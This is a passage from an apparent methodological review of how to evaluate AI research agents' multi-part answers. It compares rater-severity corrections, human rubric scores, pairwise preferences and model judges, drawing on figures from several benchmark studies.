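Standard models assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone and doesn't change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions both assumptions, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also warns that severity can drift. The *Persuasion* answer shows why a fixed correction can fail. The lenient members averaged 3 points more than the panel, but subtracting 3 points from their scores for this answer would leave 3.25 and 4.5, still above the panel's 1.0. They were generous in general but especially to wrong answers, possibly because they read the rule about wrong parts differently.

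*Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate speech ratings, argues that researchers shouldn't simply adjust a Rasch model until it fits the scores, because a poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured. For the novels, the useful response would be to rewrite the rule about wrong parts and train the raters on it.

Raters can still disagree considerably even after a good correction. In the study by Cong and colleagues, the fitted model allowed for severity, criterion and thresholds, but its predictions typically missed people's actual scores by nearly 0.9 of a point (root-mean-square error 0.892). A miss counted as large if it was above the median across all four qualities. Coherence had the most large misses, at 57.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% for relevance. Coherence is the closest of the four to synthesis, so raters of multi-part answers may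 well face the same difficulty.

Researchers cannot correct for rater severity if one person grades only Agent 1's answers and another grades only Agent 2's. A low average could then mean a severe rater or a weak agent, and there is no way to determine which from the scores alone. A milder version of this problem arises when each rater covers only a few queries. *DeepResearch Bench* limited each annotator to three queries to obtain a variety of views, which leaves little evidence of how severe any one annotator is.

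A correction also can't establish the right level. It can put the panel and the lenient members on one scale, but whether a typical answer deserves a 5 or an 8 depends on what the rubric is supposed to mean. A correction can't reveal a fault that nobody noticed, either. An adjudicator who has the rubric and the evidence can do both.

### What a report of human scores should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether another group of raters would have reached the same result:

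- How many people scored each answer, how many raters there were in total, and whether the same people scored every agent.
- Whether they scored alone or jointly, and whether they could see a reference answer, the agent's name or the tool record.
- Absolute and rank agreement for each criterion, with the name of the measure and a confidence interval.
- Whether each figure describes one score or a mean, since 0.29 and 0.62 can come from the same study.
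- Percentage agreement and the number of answers at each score, so that readers can recognise crowding.
- Each rater's average, and the results both before and after any correction for severity.

Sumit and colleagues cover most of this and plan to release the individual ratings, which matter because a single summary can depend heavily on whose standard it uses. For example, 37% of the system's answers were at least "good" by the mean of the four scores, but only 20% were by the panel's scores alone.

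## Comparing rubric scores with preferences and model judges

Researchers can avoid the problem of rater severity by asking people which of two answers is better instead of asking for scores, or by giving the rubric to a model judge. They often check a judge against people's preferences. This is a weak check for multi-part answers, because a preference covers the whole answer and a completeness score covers only one quality.

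### What each method leaves out

Strict and lenient raters can both prefer Z to W, but that preference doesn't record that W lacks a recommendation or show that Z is good enough to use. Someone comparing W with X has to choose between an incomplete answer and a self-contradictory one. If an agent's answers win 60% of such comparisons, its developer still doesn't know how many of those answers were complete.

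A model judge can mark every part and grade thousands of answers, but it may not apply the rubric as a person would. Its instructions can also lead it to pass answers that leave something out. Guo and colleagues have a judge compare an agent's answer with a reference answer and give a single pass or fail, and they instruct it to prioritize meeting the user's core need over exhaustive detail. W could pass if the judge treated the contract advice as a detail.

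A single helpfulness score has a similar weakness. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a misspelled query to a shopping agent about a television's audio inputs and a 3.5 mm connector. The agent gave the number of inputs but ignored the connector. A low helpfulness score would show that something was wrong with the answer, but not which part was missing.

### Five experts compare research reports

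*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* examines how well preferences can validate a judge. It uses ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for research agents that answer computer science questions with long, cited reports. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores four qualities and averages them:

- Coverage is the share of required points that the report includes.
- Relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
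- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Five experts, four of them with doctorates, compared reports from six systems on 200 questions. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged every set of three reports. The researchers converted each set of medals into three pairwise choices.

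The two experts made the same choice only 55.0% of the time, counting a tie against a win as a full disagreement. According to the paper, giving half credit in those cases raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit for a tie against a win would explain the reported figure.

The researchers then compared the medals with the judge's scores using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation.

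| What they compared | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Whole systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Single answers | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The judge ranked the research assistant Elicit second, and the experts ranked it fifth. The researchers had put all reports into one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to follow. They removed Elicit only after seeing the disagreement, so the 1.00 is a poor guide to how the judge would do on new systems. The system-level figures are also sensitive to small changes, since swapping two adjacent systems in one ranking of five changes tau by 0.2.

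In a smaller experiment, five experts rated the four qualities separately before awarding medals, which took 90 minutes for three reports. They rated coverage on a five-point scale, according to whether the report included everything they had expected. Four of them first graded reports for 20 benchmark questions in or near their fields, then all five did so for 25 questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often the judge's scores favoured the same report as the experts' medals or ratings.

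| Judge's score | Near field: medals | Near field: rating of the same quality | Own questions: medals | Own questions: rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

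The coverage score looks useless when compared with the medals, but moderately good when compared with the experts' own coverage ratings. The result for citation precision barely changed between the two comparisons, perhaps because the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked the same claims as the judge, and agreement rose to 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall. The judge was usually more lenient than the researchers. A fixed list of parts should also improve agreement, because people and the judge would mark the same things.

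Only one expert rated each report in the smaller experiment, so we can't tell how closely two experts would have agreed about coverage. The percentages are also uncertain by more than ten points either way because they are based on only 60 and 75 pairs.

The paper concludes that the judge is more like someone with general knowledge of the field than a specialist in the exact topic. The overall figures, 65.0% and 57.3%, support this, but the relevance figures point the other way, and either difference could be due to chance. The second set also had different questions, an extra expert and a replacement for Elicit.

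The experts deferred to the judge more often outside their exact topics, which is better evidence that expertise matters. When they reviewed 151 disagreements about relevance, they kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, whether or not the topic was their own. On their own topics, they more often called the difference subjective.

### Why preferences can rank systems but not validate completeness

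Preferences rank systems more reliably when averaged over many comparisons. If a single comparison favours the better of two agents only 60% of the time, that agent will still win the majority of 100 independent comparisons about 97% of the time. Better systems also tend to be better in several ways at once, so almost any sensible score will put them in roughly the right order.

Neither point helps with a completeness score for one answer. Y and Z both answer every part of the buyer's query, so a good judge gives them equal marks for completeness. The buyer prefers Z because its advice uses the findings. Validating the judge against that preference counts the correct tie as an error, and a worse judge that gave higher completeness marks to whichever answer it preferred would appear more accurate.

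People also weigh qualities differently. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the medals one expert awarded most closely matched that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to citation recall. A judge that measured coverage perfectly could still predict the first expert's choices better than the second's.

The judge's agreement with the experts also depends on which systems are compared. It matched them on 43.4% of pairs when the two best systems were compared, and on 83.7% when the best was compared with the worst. Testing a judge on systems that differ widely in quality can therefore make it look better.

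### Two raters and 120 health queries

Kim and colleagues also had two raters compare the single-agent and multi-agent answers to the same 120 health check-up queries. The raters worked independently, saw the answers in random order without knowing which system wrote them, and had to choose one. One rater preferred the multi-agent answer in 66.7% of cases and the other in 68.3%. They made the same choice on 110 queries, for a kappa of 0.810.

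This agreement is far closer than that among the five experts, but the task was easier. The answers averaged about 500 characters, ties were impossible, and the single-agent system ran only about a third of the agents the queries needed. Both raters also worked in quality assurance, checking chatbot responses for the company that developed the system. Hiding the systems' names limits favouritism, but the raters may have shared the company's idea of a good answer. Neither had clinical training, so their choices are weak evidence of medical quality.

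The multi-agent answers were longer, which could explain some of the preference. Among the 22 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 15%, the raters preferred the multi-agent answer in 59.1% and 50.0% of cases. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance, but with so few pairs, neither rules out a real preference of about two-thirds. Detecting a preference that strong with 80% probability would take roughly 70 length-matched pairs.

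Four model judges scored the same answers with the rubric. Kim and colleagues took the answer with the higher total as each judge's preference and asked the judge to choose when the totals were equal. The judges matched the raters on 73.1% to 90.0% of queries. The lower figure is only modestly better than the 66.7% and 68.3% agreement that would have resulted from always picking the multi-agent answer.

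Even the 90% agreement doesn't validate the rubric's separate scores. The raters never marked whether an answer covered each request, so a judge could match their choices and still be wrong about coverage.

High agreement on a forced choice doesn't show that one-to-five scores are reliable either, because raters can prefer the same answer and still disagree on the scores for both. The health study's four judges all favoured the multi-agent system, but their average totals for the single-agent answers ranged from 1.460 to 1.695 out of 2. That gap of 0.235 is larger than the improvement any of them found in the multi-agent system (0.103 to 0.186). With a release threshold of 1.6, the single-agent system would have passed under two judges and failed under the other two.

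### Testing model judges against human marks

A better test is to have people and the model judge mark the same answers on the same criterion. ResearchRubrics did this and reported a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 for agreement on two-level marks, but many other checks of model judges are smaller or less direct.

In Wang and colleagues' *RubricAtlas*, the first author, a finance graduate student, marked 300 checks on research agents' reports without seeing the verdicts of the two judging systems. The author agreed with the judges on 74.3% and 71.7% of checks, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.43. The judges' kappa with each other on the full set was 0.71. The 300 checks included a disproportionate number on which the judges disagreed, so the comparison is biased against them. Because only one person marked the checks, we also can't tell how often that person was wrong.

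The two judges agreed much less about flawed reasoning than about missing content. Across ten general rules, such as one against overlooking a source's qualifications, their median kappa was 0.16. For the rule about qualifications, one judge flagged 341 questions and the other flagged 25, but only eight were flagged by both. This suggests that model judges may be unreliable when they grade synthesis with a loosely worded rule, though the judges' different settings may also have contributed to the disagreement.

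*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents on tasks with several goals. Three people reviewed a model judge's scores and rated their agreement as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (full). Their average rating was 1.24 when the judge scored each answer once, and 1.43 when the researchers averaged five runs with the criteria in different orders. An average of 1.43 could mean full agreement on 43% of scores and partial agreement on the rest, or full agreement on 71.5% and none on the rest. The reviewers saw the judge's score first, which makes it easier to accept a score they would not have given themselves.

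Small samples are another problem. Lu and colleagues checked their helpfulness judge against the majority label of three experts on 30 samples and found a rank correlation of 0.75. With so few samples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

A model judge also needs a good rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers to chat, coding and similar requests, none involving tool-using agents. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human preference on 58% of pairs when it wrote its own rubric and on 85% when it used one written by people. The other six models tested this way gained between 22 and 28 percentage points from human rubrics.

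Some of the remaining errors came from how judges combined their marks. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. The pairs were deliberately hard, so error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower. Still, it seems safer to have the judge mark each criterion and let a program apply the weights, caps and gates.

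### How unreliable human marks limit the test

Noise in the human marks makes every judge look worse. Suppose a perfect judge always gives an answer its true quality. If r is again the reliability of the human scores, then:

highest correlation to expect = √r

In the study of novels, a single score had a reliability of 0.46 for ranking answers, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.68. The mean of four scores had a reliability of 0.77, which raises the limit to 0.88. A judge with a correlation of 0.65 could therefore be nearly perfect in one study and mediocre in another.

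A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between people as the ceiling. Suppose two people each pick the better of two reports 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 68% of pairs, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 80%. So a judge that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other may be as error-prone as they are.

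Mistakes that people and the judge share raise their agreement instead of lowering it. If both favour long answers, their agreement will be high even if the long answers aren't better. Keeping only the cases where people agree with each other doesn't solve this, and it removes many of the hard cases.

Testing judges with planted faults avoids some of these problems because the right mark is known in advance. Wang and colleagues took a set of reports, deleted every passage in each that answered one analytical question, and had the *RubricAtlas* judges score the reports again. For the 27 affected questions they analysed, average completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under the other. Scores for questions whose answers were left intact changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges rescored unchanged reports.

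A study of the buyer's query could do the same by deleting the recommendation from Z. The judge should then mark part 4 missing and keep its scores for parts 1 to 3 unchanged. Changing Z's last reason to "because Firm A grew faster" would test whether the judge detects a contradiction. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so these tests can show that a judge is bad more convincingly than they can show that it is good.

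### Which method to use

A human rubric is the best choice when a decision depends on the level of quality, such as whether an agent is good enough to release, or when a developer needs to know which parts of an answer are missing. It is also necessary for a new kind of query, because there are no trusted marks yet to test a model judge against. Two or more people should mark at least some of the same answers so that readers can see how reliable the marks are.

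Preferences are better for choosing between two versions of an agent, especially when the differences are hard to describe in rubric levels. They can still be slow to collect, as raters took 45 to 50 minutes for three research reports. If the developer wants to know why one version won, raters can mark missing parts and contradictions before they choose. Comparing answers of similar length, with enough pairs planned from the start, would help show whether raters prefer an answer for its content or its length.

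A model judge makes sense when there are too many answers for people to mark, provided that people write the rubric and check a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. With a sample of 200 answers and 80% agreement on a criterion, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Rare faults need separate checks because a random sample may not include any. The main judge in the health study found a contradiction between parts in only one of 240 answers, so testing a judge on answers with planted contradictions would be more informative. People should repeat the spot checks when the agent, the judge or the rubric changes, because a judge that handled last year's short answers well may miss an omission in a much longer report.
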